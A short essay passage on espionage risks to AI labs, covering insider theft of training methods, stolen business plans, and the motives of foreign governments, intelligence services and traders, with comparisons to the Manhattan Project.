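Criminal gangs have little use for a stolen training method, but an engineer like Linwei Ding, formerly of Google, could use one. The Manhattan Project had no real equivalent of an employee who takes secrets to start his own company, so its history understates this risk. Such a thief usually takes what his job lets him see, and he is more likely than a professional agent to leave traces.

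A lab's business plans are its easiest secrets to steal, because they pass through ordinary office software and meetings, both of which proved easy to get into in 2026. A foreign government may want them for reasons that had no counterpart in the bomb project. Gulf states invest in AI labs and host their data centres, so knowing what a lab's executives are willing to accept could help them in negotiations. An intelligence service can also use the plans to work out which employees to approach. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, criminals have a motive too, because unpublished results or news of a coming product could be worth money to a trader. But most of this information loses its value within months, when the company announces the product or publishes its accounts.
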